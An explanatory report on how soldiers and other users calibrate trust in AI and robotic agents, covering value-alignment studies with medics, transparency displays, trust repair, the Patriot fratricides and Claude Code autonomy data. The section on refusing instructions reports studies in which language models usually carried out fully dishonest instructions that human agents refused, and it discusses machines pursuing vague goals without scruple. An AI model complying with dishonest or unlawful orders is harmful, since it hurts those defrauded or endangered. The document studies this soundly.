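Suppose a medic scores 0.4 for merit and 0.7 for affiliation. One casualty is a comrade who caused the accident and the other is a blameless stranger. The model rates treating the comrade first at 0.1 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation, and treating the stranger first at 0.9 and 0.1. The squared distances from the medic's profile are 0.13 and 0.61, so the machine chooses the closer option and treats the comrade first. For a medic who scores 0.8 and 0.3, the distances are 0.85 and 0.05, and the machine treats the stranger first.

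The method depends on the model's ratings being right, which researchers can check using scenarios whose options people have already labelled. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), each answer to a triage question is labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute, and most scenarios test one attribute at a time. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) argues that a proper test also needs labels that let researchers try any trade-off between values, and adapts two existing datasets to provide them. Cohn and colleagues also tested a quite different machine, which retrieved past triage decisions that suited both the patient and the profile.

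They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions, to score how closely a machine matched a person. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and, measured in bits, 1 if they don't overlap. If a medic chooses to save the larger group in 80 per cent of cases, the divergence is about 0.03 for a machine that does so in 60 per cent and 0.28 for one that does so in 20 per cent.

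However, a perfect score is possible even when they make different decisions. If both save the larger group in 80 per cent of cases but make their exceptions in different cases, they agree in only 60 per cent. To judge whether the machine matches his intent, a commander would want to know whether it makes its exceptions where he would.

### Do medics trust a machine that decides as they do?

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics. Each participant took the attribute assessment, and the researchers picked the available profiles closest to and furthest from the participant's own. Participants then saw the decisions of three kinds of machine. The aligned machine followed the closest profile, the misaligned machine followed the furthest, and the baseline followed none. Participants rated how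 much they trusted each decision-maker.

In the multi-attribute study, 64 participants gave 256 ratings. Participants tended to trust a machine more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was a modest 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Even if all the ratings were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.11 to 0.34, and they are not independent because each participant gave four.

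When participants had to choose between the aligned machine and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. This matches the programme's second-phase goal, which according to Kitware was to raise the preference for aligned machines from 60 to 85 per cent.

The weak correlation is compatible with the strong preference because ratings vary for many reasons, including how generous each person is with high marks. A direct choice removes most of that variation, so even a small difference can decide it if nearly everyone sees that difference the same way. But a forced choice does not let a medic keep the decision for himself. He may prefer the aligned machine to the baseline and still not want either to make decisions about his patients.

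The programme's earlier results were less consistent. Cohn and colleagues first tried the method on 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, and found that alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute they tested. They thought they had asked too few questions and that the scenarios had left people unsure how to apply their priorities. In the next study they added injury scores to make the trade-offs clearer, and showed participants the options the machine had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for the number of lives saved, but not for quality of life.

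They then rescored the same data by comparing each participant's answers with those of a larger reference group. This time, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but they adopted it after the old one gave a disappointing result, so it needs a test on new participants.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, studied 263 civilians with no medical training, using a simpler definition of alignment. Participants made a triage choice and then saw a synthetic decision-maker make either the same choice (aligned) or the opposite one (misaligned) in a similar situation. Alignment multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Participants who saw no explanation of the choice trusted the decision-maker somewhat less, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). Smith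 and colleagues suggested that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the machine, but there was no clear sign of this in their statistical model.

| Who took part | Source | What alignment meant | Relationship with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 military and civilian medical staff | Cohn and colleagues | Similar profile on one attribute | Not significant |
| 63 military medical staff | McVay and colleagues | Similar decisions on one attribute | r = 0.22 |
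| 64 military medical staff | McVay and colleagues | Similar decisions on several attributes | r = 0.23 |
| 263 civilians | Smith and colleagues | Same choice in a similar case | r = 0.22 (45 people) and 0.15 (218 people) |

The two military groups probably overlap, since only 75 people were recruited for both. The programme's journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), reports two other studies. In one, alignment predicted trust across six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario. The other made the medicine more realistic and added two types of AI, and alignment predicted trust and willingness to use them. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but the effect is small wherever the researchers reported a correlation.

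In the studies that Cohn and colleagues describe, participants did not know whether they were judging a human or a machine. This sensibly kept general opinions about AI out of the ratings. But a medic in the field would know, and it is unclear whether that would make him more or less willing to delegate. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred that humans make life-and-death decisions, partly because machines seemed to lack the mind that moral judgement requires. They also cite Candrian and Scherer, who found people more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, because something without motives of its own seemed less likely to betray them.

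### Does agreement show that a machine is reliable?

*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, a study of how people react to an AI's moral verdicts, points out that favouring those who share one's beliefs is not always bias. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and a machine is equally likely to be an accurate one that is right 90 per cent of the time or one that guesses at random. A medic who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with the accurate machine in 74 per cent of cases and with the guessing machine in 50 per cent. If the medic and the machine agree five times in a row, the medic's confidence that the machine is the accurate one should rise from 50 per cent to about 88 per cent.

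This reasoning only works if the medic and the machine make their mistakes independently. If engineers align the machine to imitate him, it will agree with him just as often when he is wrong, so he can learn almost nothing about its quality from its agreement.

DARPA could reply that these decisions have no right answer, so the machine can't be wrong. On this view, a commander who wants a machine to use his priorities when he can't be reached should look for one that decides as he would, and an alignment score comes close to measuring how well it matches his intent. This is a good reply where values are concerned, but triage also depends on facts, which the programme's alignment score doesn't cover. A machine with exactly the medic's priorities may misread a blood pressure or overlook a wound. Herrmann and colleagues would count the machine's accuracy and the actions open to it alongside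 its values.

Experts can also hold priorities that are wrong. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. A medic with a high affiliation focus breaks this rule if he treats men from his own unit before an enemy soldier with worse injuries, and a machine set to his profile would break it every time. Cohn and colleagues similarly warn that a machine aligned to a medic who values quality of life highly might put severely disabled patients last. They want doctrine to set a baseline that personal profiles cannot override.

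It is also unclear whether people should want a machine like themselves. DARPA began by looking for the attributes of trusted decision-makers, but the experiments matched machines to the person delegating. A young medic who knows that he freezes under fire might do better with a machine that resembles his calmest instructor.

The experiments do not show whether participants' trust was well calibrated, because they did not compare it with how well the machines performed. Researchers could test this by giving medics four machines, one for each combination of aligned or misaligned priorities and sound or careless clinical decisions. If medics trusted the careless aligned machine more than the sound misaligned one, shared priorities would be leading them to overlook its incompetence.

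The programme tested whether its profiles predict behaviour outside multiple-choice questions. McVay and colleagues put participants in a virtual-reality emergency where they could move freely, and report that the attribute assessment predicted the order in which participants treated and evacuated casualties and how they reacted to a threat. This supports the claim that the profiles measure something real about people, but it does not show that a machine with the same profile would behave well in the same emergency.

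### People who misjudge their own ability

People deciding whether to delegate have to judge their own ability as well as the machine's. Andreas Fügener and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied this by having people and an AI classify images, a task with right answers. The AI was better on average. In some conditions people could pass images to the AI, and in others the AI could pass images to people.

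A person and an AI together did better than the AI alone when the AI delegated, even to people who were poor at the task. There was no such benefit when people delegated. They did not seem to dislike the AI, and they sensibly tried to keep the easy images and hand over the hard ones, but they misjudged which images were easy or hard for them.

A simple example shows how much this can lower accuracy. Suppose a person is right about 90 per cent of easy images and 50 per cent of hard ones, the AI is right about 80 per cent of both, and the two kinds are equally common. If he keeps the easy images and delegates the hard ones, the pair is right 85 per cent of the time. If he can't tell which are which and delegates a random half, the pair is right 75 per cent of the time, less than the 80 per cent he would get by delegating everything. Perfectly calibrated trust in the AI would not help him, because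 he is misjudging his own accuracy.

This suggests that a commander might sometimes do better to let a robot decide when to ask for help. A robot that radios him when it is unsure about a ford could make better use of his judgement than he would by choosing its tasks beforehand. But the AI delegated well because its uncertainty was informative for the kind of photograph it had learned from. In a situation its designers did not foresee, a robot may be confidently wrong and so not ask for help.

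Knowing a little about AI may also make people worse at deciding when to rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

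The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves, and a description of the adviser as highly competent also affected their choices. The experiment can't establish whether a short introductory course would turn sceptical soldiers into credulous ones, because Horowitz and Kahn did not choose how much each person knew about AI, and people who learn about AI may differ from others in many ways. The participants were also members of the public, and officers who identify aircraft for a living may know better when they need help.

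### Giving way to a machine that guesses

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested whether people defer to robots in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire on it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds.

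In both experiments, participants reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with, and became less accurate as a result. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, and gives way in two thirds of his disagreements with a random adviser, will be right only about 57 per cent of the time. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and making it more humanlike had only a modest effect. Participants who thought the robot was intelligent gave way more readily.

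Some deference was reasonable because the task was hard and participants had good reason to doubt their memories. If they assumed that a robot in such an experiment would be right more often than they were, switching was rational. But they had no record of the robot's performance or other evidence for this assumption, and they relied on it in a decision to kill someone. They had also seen the images themselves, whereas an officer approving a distant robot's target often has not.

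*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) describes an online experiment in which people were less careful when they had to judge each piece of advice before acting on it. The 192 participants played imagery analysts and looked at 21 pictures that an AI had supposedly labelled. One group had to say whether they agreed with the AI, while the other only acknowledged its advice. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate such decisions to the AI in future, which would mean letting it catalogue the images itself.

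Participants who had judged the advice first were consistently more willing to delegate. The AI was right 48 per cent of the time, but nobody told the participants this. They also believed that the labels came from several different systems, so they could not easily learn how good any one of them was. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about how people treat a machine they know well. But armies often require an operator to approve each of a machine's outputs as a safeguard, and this result suggests that routinely approving them might make the operator more willing to stop checking. A test with soldiers and a machine of known reliability would show whether the effect persists with experience.

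People in these experiments relied on machines both too little and too much. They kept images they should have passed on, rejected advice because it came from an AI, and abandoned correct answers because a robot disagreed. A general campaign to make soldiers trust machines more, or less, would therefore improve some soldiers' decisions and worsen others'.

### Instructions that an agent ought to refuse

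Delegation can also go wrong because of what people ask machines to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies of this problem with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number, so they could gain by lying.

When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they had a machine report for them and had to write a rule stating what it should report for each number, about three quarters were honest. When they only had to set a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, 12 to 16 per cent were honest. People seem to have found it much easier to cheat when they could ask for profit without spelling out a false report.

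Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. The instructions for machines were not always more dishonest than those for humans, but human agents refused fully dishonest instructions more often than not, whereas the language models usually carried them out. The agents differed in the same way in a second task, about tax evasion.

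The researchers also added safeguards to the models' instructions. Explicitly forbidding misreporting in the specific task reduced cheating more than general appeals to ethics did, but usually did not eliminate it.

These results bear on mission command, because soldiers have a duty to disobey orders that are clearly unlawful. If a commander tells a platoon to clear a village "whatever it takes", a lieutenant may ask what he means, while a machine that turns the same words into a goal could pursue it without asking. Mission orders, like the dial, specify a result and leave out the method. That is useful when the superior is honest and the subordinate has scruples, but when the subordinate has none, it lets a superior get an improper result without having to describe it, perhaps even to himself.

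The safeguard that worked best, forbidding a specific act, is also the hardest to extend to unforeseen situations. Someone can forbid a machine to misreport dice rolls because he knows it will be reporting them. Pigeau and McCann's point about implicit intent applies here, because a commander can't list every improper act that he or his successor might ask for.

The comparison may overstate people's willingness to refuse improper orders, though. The human agents were strangers in an online study who would lose only a small payment by refusing. A soldier who refuses has to defy a superior with power over his career, in front of comrades who may be obeying. Human soldiers have carried out many criminal orders, and no experiment has given soldiers and machines the same improper military order. Developers have also replaced the language models that Köbis and colleagues tested, and newer ones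 might refuse more often. An army could not simply reward them for refusing, because a machine that rejects lawful orders whenever they sound harsh would be as useless to the lieutenant at the river as one that accepts every order.

Aligning an agent to its commander creates a further difficulty. If the commander wants to leave wounded prisoners until last, a machine set to his profile will have been designed with similar priorities, and his order will be a good match for them. The machine could refuse the order only on the basis of limits from another source, such as law or doctrine, that he could not change.

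## Can design and joint training bring trust in machines into line with their reliability?

People who work with a machine have to learn when to depend on it, even when it follows the same priorities they do. An army can redesign the machine to show more of what it is doing and how certain its conclusions are, or train soldiers and machines together. Either method may raise trust, but it is harder to show that trust rises only where the machine is reliable.

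### What makes people trust a robot

In 2007 the US military sent an armed ground robot called SWORD to Iraq, where it never fired a shot because soldiers did not trust it. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, mention the robot as an example of low trust but add that malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, so the soldiers' distrust may have been quite well calibrated.

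Their meta-analysis combined ten papers that correlated trust with other things and eleven that reported experiments. The experimental figures below are in standard deviations.

| What varied | Correlation with trust | Experimental effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The robot's attributes, such as its personality or likeness to a human | 0.03 | 0.47 |
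| The task, team and surroundings | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Performance affects trust most, which is reassuring because a robot that fails less often deserves more trust. But the experimental figure for performance rests on only two studies, compared with eight for attributes. If a friendlier manner can raise trust by nearly half a standard deviation, designers can make people trust a robot more without making it more reliable.

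Almost all the studies measured trust only once, with a questionnaire after a single encounter. They can show that trust responds to performance, but not that it responds by the right amount. If a robot's success rate falls from 95 to 60 per cent and an operator's expectation falls from 95 to 85, his trust has fallen with the robot's performance, but he now overestimates its success rate by 25 percentage points. Hancock and colleagues themselves called for comparisons between people's perceptions of robots and what robots can do.

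They also warned that the small effect of human characteristics might reflect a shortage of studies, and it probably did. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, the 2021 update of the meta-analysis, found significant influences on trust from the person, the robot and the context.

The 2024 synthesis *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* sorted studies by the kind of risk people faced. It concludes that researchers should concentrate on improving robots' performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. This advice is sensible, but the statistics only partly support it. The analysis found a significant result when it considered each kind of risk separately but none when it compared the kinds with one another, so it is unclear whether uncertainty about reliability matters more than other risks.

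### Showing what the machine is doing, and why

Designers can also leave the robot's performance alone and make it easier to judge. Engineers call a machine transparent when people can see what it is doing and why. The US Army Research Laboratory's model of transparency starts from situation awareness, which means noticing what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe three levels of information that a display can give. For a robot on its way to a ford, they might look like this:

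- Level 1 covers its current state, goal and plan. It is 400 metres from the ford and following the track under the trees.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning. It chose the track because the enemy could see it on the open ground.
- Level 3 adds what it expects and how uncertain that is. It should arrive at ten past three, and it puts the chance that the ford will bear a truck at 70 per cent.

An operator with only the first level can see that the robot has taken the long way round but can't tell whether there was a good reason. With the second, he can correct it if he knows the enemy has left. With the third, he knows to send someone with a pole before he sends any trucks.

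Boyce and colleagues tested the model on 45 college students, who watched a simulated ground robot travel with a squad and answered questions about it. One group saw only the robot's status, a second saw its status and reasoning, and a third also saw its projections and uncertainty. Trust, measured with a version of the questionnaire Jian's team published in 2000, rose during the experiment only in the second group. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. Boyce and colleagues write that the displays could improve both trust and situation awareness. That is a generous reading, because the students who trusted the robot more did not clearly understand it better. The students' job was to monitor the robot, so the experiment did not test whether they would rely on it at the right times.

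*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured reliance. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. A software agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route, which they had to accept or reject while also watching for threats. Some recommendations were wrong. The researchers counted how often people accepted bad recommendations and rejected good ones, to distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

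In the first experiment, participants had information only about the route they were on. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding further information that they found ambiguous made them complacent again. Their performance also fell, and their trust became less well calibrated. For example, if the display reports fog on the main route with a time stamp showing that the report is four hours old, an operator who doesn't know how long fog lasts may find it easiest to let the agent decide.

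In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference to complacency this time, and results varied more with the individual. Seeing the reasoning may help most when people have no other way to check a recommendation. Ambiguous information seemed to do harm in both experiments, so an army shouldn't assume that the display with the most information is the safest.

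The clearest favourable result comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle with an agent that offered two plans for each mission and recommended one. Its recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight because it did not account for outside information such as the commander's intent. As the agent's transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted it more, and their workload did not increase.

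| Experiment | Did transparency improve decisions? | Did it change stated trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Boyce and colleagues | Not tested | Rose only with status and reasoning |
| Wright and colleagues, one route known | Yes, until ambiguous information was added | Calibration worsened with ambiguous information |
| Wright and colleagues, both routes known | Little effect on complacency | Varied between individuals |
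| *Intelligent Agent Transparency* | Yes | Rose |

Other work suggests that trust and good decisions can change independently. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on ships that steer themselves away from collisions, found that transparency affected people's situation awareness and performance but not their workload. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a household healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered. Changing how transparent and sociable the robot was made no significant difference to five ratings of trust, including its perceived reliability and honesty of purpose.

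A display can work well and still produce that last result. If it correctly shows that a robot is good on roads and bad in water, an operator should trust the robot more on roads and less in water, and his average rating might not change. Correct acceptances and rejections are a better measure of a display than a rise in trust. Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* treats appropriate reliance as one of the aims of transparency and reviews the effects of transparency on performance, response time and how people feel about the system.

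### How sure is the machine?

Under Level 3 of the model, a machine should display its uncertainty, most simply as a number. In the earlier jamming example, the operator who always expected the robot's average success rate never delegated and earned 2 per task. If the robot displayed its correct chance of success before each task, he would delegate only when the signals were clear, and would earn 5 per task.

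This gain depends entirely on the figures being right. If the robot succeeded 60 per cent of the time under jamming but displayed 85 per cent, and he believed it, he would delegate everything and earn less than he did without the display. Confidence figures are most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, because engineers adjust them using past cases.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked participants to predict people's incomes with help from an AI. Seeing the AI's confidence in each case helped participants rely on it more when it was likely to be right, but did not improve the joint accuracy of participants and AI. One reason may be that people and the AI found the same cases hard. Similarly, an operator who can judge a river's depth no better than his robot can has reason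 to worry when he learns that the robot is unsure, but he still doesn't know where to cross.

An AI's displayed confidence can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. Li and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence, and that the change could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the effect. Feedback on a battlefield is slow, so the effect could lead to poor delegation there; Fügener's experiments showed that people delegate badly when they misjudge their own ability. A lieutenant who has spent a month working with a robot that displays high confidence may become surer of her own guesses about rivers without becoming more accurate.

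### After a mistake

Even a robot with a good display will sometimes fail in front of the people who depend on it. Engineers have tried programming robots to respond by apologising, explaining, promising to do better, denying the fault or offering compensation. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 studies of such methods, with 3,763 participants, and compared the methods with making no attempt to repair trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Esterwood called it not practically meaningful.

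He concluded that researchers needed to change direction. The weak effect may be good news for a commander. If a robot succeeds at 18 of 20 crossings and then fails at the next, its record falls from 90 to 86 per cent, so the commander's expectation of success should also fall by about four points. If the failure shakes him so much that his expectation falls to 50 per cent, something should raise it again. But if an apology raises it to 95 per cent, his trust is less well calibrated than if he had looked at the record.

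An explanation can do more than an apology because it may contain evidence. If mud covered the depth sensor and a soldier has now wiped it clean, the failure is weaker evidence of how the robot will handle the next crossing. If the robot cannot recognise soft mud, the failure is strong evidence of how it will perform at any muddy river, but very weak evidence of how it will perform on roads. The commander would need to check that the explanation is true, since a program can produce a convincing reason unrelated to the fault.

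People seem to distinguish between kinds of failure. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants encountered a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness that the study measured, while admitting a choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability, not its perceived benevolence or integrity.

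That reaction is reasonable. A partner with a poor sensor may endanger you where threats are hard to see, but one that knowingly trades your safety for speed may do so whenever safety and speed conflict. In mission command, that trade might match the commander's intent if he valued speed highly enough. The soldier at risk and the commander who set the priorities could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same robot.

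The study found no differences between human and robotic partners. This counts against the idea that soldiers will judge a machine only as a tool, though it doesn't prove that people treat humans and machines identically. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) similarly found that failures of integrity reduced moral trust more, while failures of competence affected trust in performance. Denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, and generally trusting people were more receptive to apologies.

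Calibrating trust is harder because an apology that does nothing for a suspicious sergeant may reassure a trusting private who was already too optimistic about the robot. Promises can also backfire. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had only apologised. Designers should presumably let a robot promise to improve only after someone has fixed the fault.

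### Exchanging roles with a robot

Displays and apologies reach an operator who is already busy. Training lets him learn beforehand what a robot will do, and lets engineers adjust the robot to him. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013), Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah, then at MIT, borrowed a method from human teams called cross-training, in which members temporarily do one another's jobs.

Their 36 participants had to put screws in three positions while a robot drilled them in. Some people like to place all the screws before any drilling starts, and others want each one drilled as soon as it is in place. Half the participants practised with a virtual robot and then switched roles with it, so that the person drilled and the robot placed the screws. The software learned what the person was likely to do next while they placed screws, and what they wanted a driller to do while they drilled.

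The other participants trained their robot by a more common method, telling it after each action whether the action was good or bad. Everyone then did the job with a real robot arm. Compared with that group, people who had exchanged roles spent 71 per cent more time moving at the same time as the robot and 41 per cent less time idle. Their expectations of the robot were closer to what its software had learned to do, and they reported trusting it more.

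These are large gains on measures of behaviour, and the trust was probably at least partly justified, because the robot had learned its partners' preferences better. But Nikolaidis and Shah did not compare trust with reliability. The task also had only three screws and a few sensible orders in which to drill them. A robot that learns when a person likes to drill has learned a routine, but initiative is needed when the routine fails. A harder test would remove one of the holes halfway through and check whether each partner could predict what the other would do.

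Exchanging roles could still teach a soldier about limits of a robot that no display would show her. If the lieutenant had to drive the robot to the ford using only its cameras and map, she would quickly notice that she couldn't judge the depth of dark water. She would then have a reason to distrust the robot's reports about rivers before she lost a truck by relying on one.

Human teams prepare for an operation mainly by talking. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two customary briefings. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and say how they will coordinate with others. In a back briefing, they explain their plans, including routes, risks and the resources they need. The researchers argue that these briefings build trust as well as understanding, but they illustrate this with examples from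 battles and measure neither trust nor understanding.

A robot could give something like a back briefing by displaying its route and the conditions under which it would abandon that route. Having a robot merely repeat the order would be even less useful than having a lieutenant do so, because software can store and repeat a sentence that its planner never uses. It would be more useful to change the situation, as in Shattuck's exercise, and see whether the robot's plan changes. Cross-training lacks an equivalent of the discussion that ends that exercise, so the robot adjusts to the person's behaviour without anyone asking whether that behaviour was wise.

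### The Patriot crews

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software tracks and classifies objects in the sky, and can recommend a launch or carry it out. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the system for the Army Research Laboratory, blamed the incidents partly on crews who trusted it without good reason. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how an army can teach people to over-rely on a machine.

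As the software took over more of the work, the Army came to treat the crews as needing less expertise. Much of their training consisted of routine drills, which taught them the steps to carry out but gave them little practice at recognising when the system was likely to be wrong. Hawley reports that tests had already shown the system could misclassify aircraft as missiles, but the problem was not adequately fixed and crews were not trained to deal with it. He argues that automation had made the job harder, because operators now had to understand the software as well as the air battle.

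Such training might have included a simple calculation. Suppose the system recognises every enemy missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. If 40,000 friendly flights and ten missiles pass within range, it will give ten correct warnings and four false ones. An operator who has heard that it is 99.99 per cent accurate with friendly aircraft may fire on every warning, although two in seven warnings are for friendly aircraft. To calibrate his trust, he needs to know how often a warning is right, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying as well as on the machine's accuracy.

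Poor training was only one of the causes. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado also criticised Patriot's overly broad rules for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement and the procedures for electronic identification. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked its usual communications with other units, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether a missile was coming at them.

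It is therefore hard to say how much trust had to do with it. A crew that gave the warning only an even chance of being right might still have fired, because waiting could have meant their own deaths. Hawley's explanation is plausible, and he knew the crews' training well, but there was no group of better-trained crews who faced the same warnings. To test his explanation, researchers could give half the crews in a study extra practice with misclassified aircraft, then give all the crews the same mixture of true and false warnings and count both the friendly aircraft they shot down and the missiles they let through. They would need to count the missiles because training that only made crews more suspicious of warnings would also reduce the number of friendly aircraft shot down.

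### Can a robot belong to a cohesive team?

Some soldiers become fond of machines rather than distrusting them. Hancock and colleagues mention a bomb disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the medal for soldiers wounded or killed by the enemy. The soldiers may have been joking, or grateful to a machine that had taken several explosions for them. Either way, the awards are evidence of their attachment to the robot, which had no attachment to them, and perhaps to one another.

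In human groups, commitment to the task predicts performance better than friendship does, but cohesion is harder to measure in human-machine teams. The usual questionnaires ask whether members like one another and share a commitment to the team's goals, which only the people can answer. If three soldiers and a robot score highly, the soldiers may just get on well with each other, and the robot may be irrelevant or even something they all complain about. Changing "teammate" to "robot" makes the question clearer but doesn't show that the answer means the same thing as it does in a human team.

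No study seems to have shown that a bond between people and a machine improves performance in the way that cohesion appears to among people. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) includes a map of the subject, with arrows from leadership and diversity to trust and shared mental models. The map usefully summarises a theory drawn mostly from research on human teams. To test it, researchers would have to change the relationship with the machine while keeping its reliability the same. They could let some teams name a robot and look after it for a month, give other teams an identical robot on the day of the test, and compare how well both used it. Affection might make soldiers maintain the robot better, but it might also lead them to risk their lives to recover it.

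Swift trust among strangers has a closer parallel in machines, since a soldier might trust an unfamiliar robot because the army certified it. The studies in Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis suggest that people form opinions about a robot after one meeting, but they don't establish that those opinions come from the robot's role or that people would risk anything on them. Researchers could test this by telling only half of a group of soldiers that a robot had passed a demanding test, then comparing how often each half let it carry something valuable.

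### Does experience teach people when to delegate?

Most of this evidence comes from short encounters in laboratories. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents found the same weakness. We may learn little about a soldier who has used a robot for a year by watching someone use an unfamiliar one for an hour, so it would help to follow people who use an agent for their own work.

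The largest body of such evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, studied how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default it asks for permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic's report, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets the increase as trust building steadily.

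Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from about 5 per cent of turns to about 9, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. The two changes are compatible. A new user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because he can refuse the next one. An experienced user may let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, much as a good commander watches for trouble without approving every move. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder jobs, which go wrong more often.

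Neither figure shows that experienced users had better-calibrated trust. Suppose an agent gets 98 per cent of familiar tasks right and 80 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and the two kinds are equally common. One user stops checking a random 40 per cent of his tasks, and 11 per cent of that unchecked work is wrong. Another also stops checking 40 per cent, but chooses only familiar tasks, so only 2 per cent of his unchecked work is wrong. Both users have the same rate of automatic approval, but the second is much better at judging when to trust the agent.

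The increase in delegation may not come from people changing their minds. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a group that liked it from the start. The agent also improved during the period. Anthropic acknowledged that some users may just have been adjusting the default settings to suit a preference for independence as they got to know the product.

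Anthropic concluded that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. The Decoder reports that the company compared its users' behaviour with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Under the threshold rule, however, a 50 per cent chance of success justifies delegating only if the benefit of a success is greater than the harm of a failure, so the cautious users may be right. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in people using it more.

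Requiring users to approve an agent's actions doesn't guarantee that they check them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure could reflect either good judgement or habit. If two requests in every hundred were dangerous, a user who refused three might have refused both dangerous ones or neither.

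A later study by Anthropic examines whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. It covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample is very large for this field, but it averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is better suited to comparing different people than to following how one person's judgement changes.

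To find out whether experience improves calibration, researchers would need to ask the same users, at intervals over a year, to estimate the agent's chance of success at each of a set of tasks. They would then need to check a random sample of the results, including those the users had approved without looking. An army could do this with soldiers and a ground robot during ordinary exercises. It would have to record every change to the robot's software, because a sergeant who has spent six months learning where one version fails may be confident but wrong about the next.

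## How can testers show that an autonomous agent will stay within intent?

An army still has to judge what a robot's recorded results show about its next mission. Commanders most need initiative in situations that nobody foresaw, and testers can't cover these by writing more scenarios, because they can only write the ones they think of.

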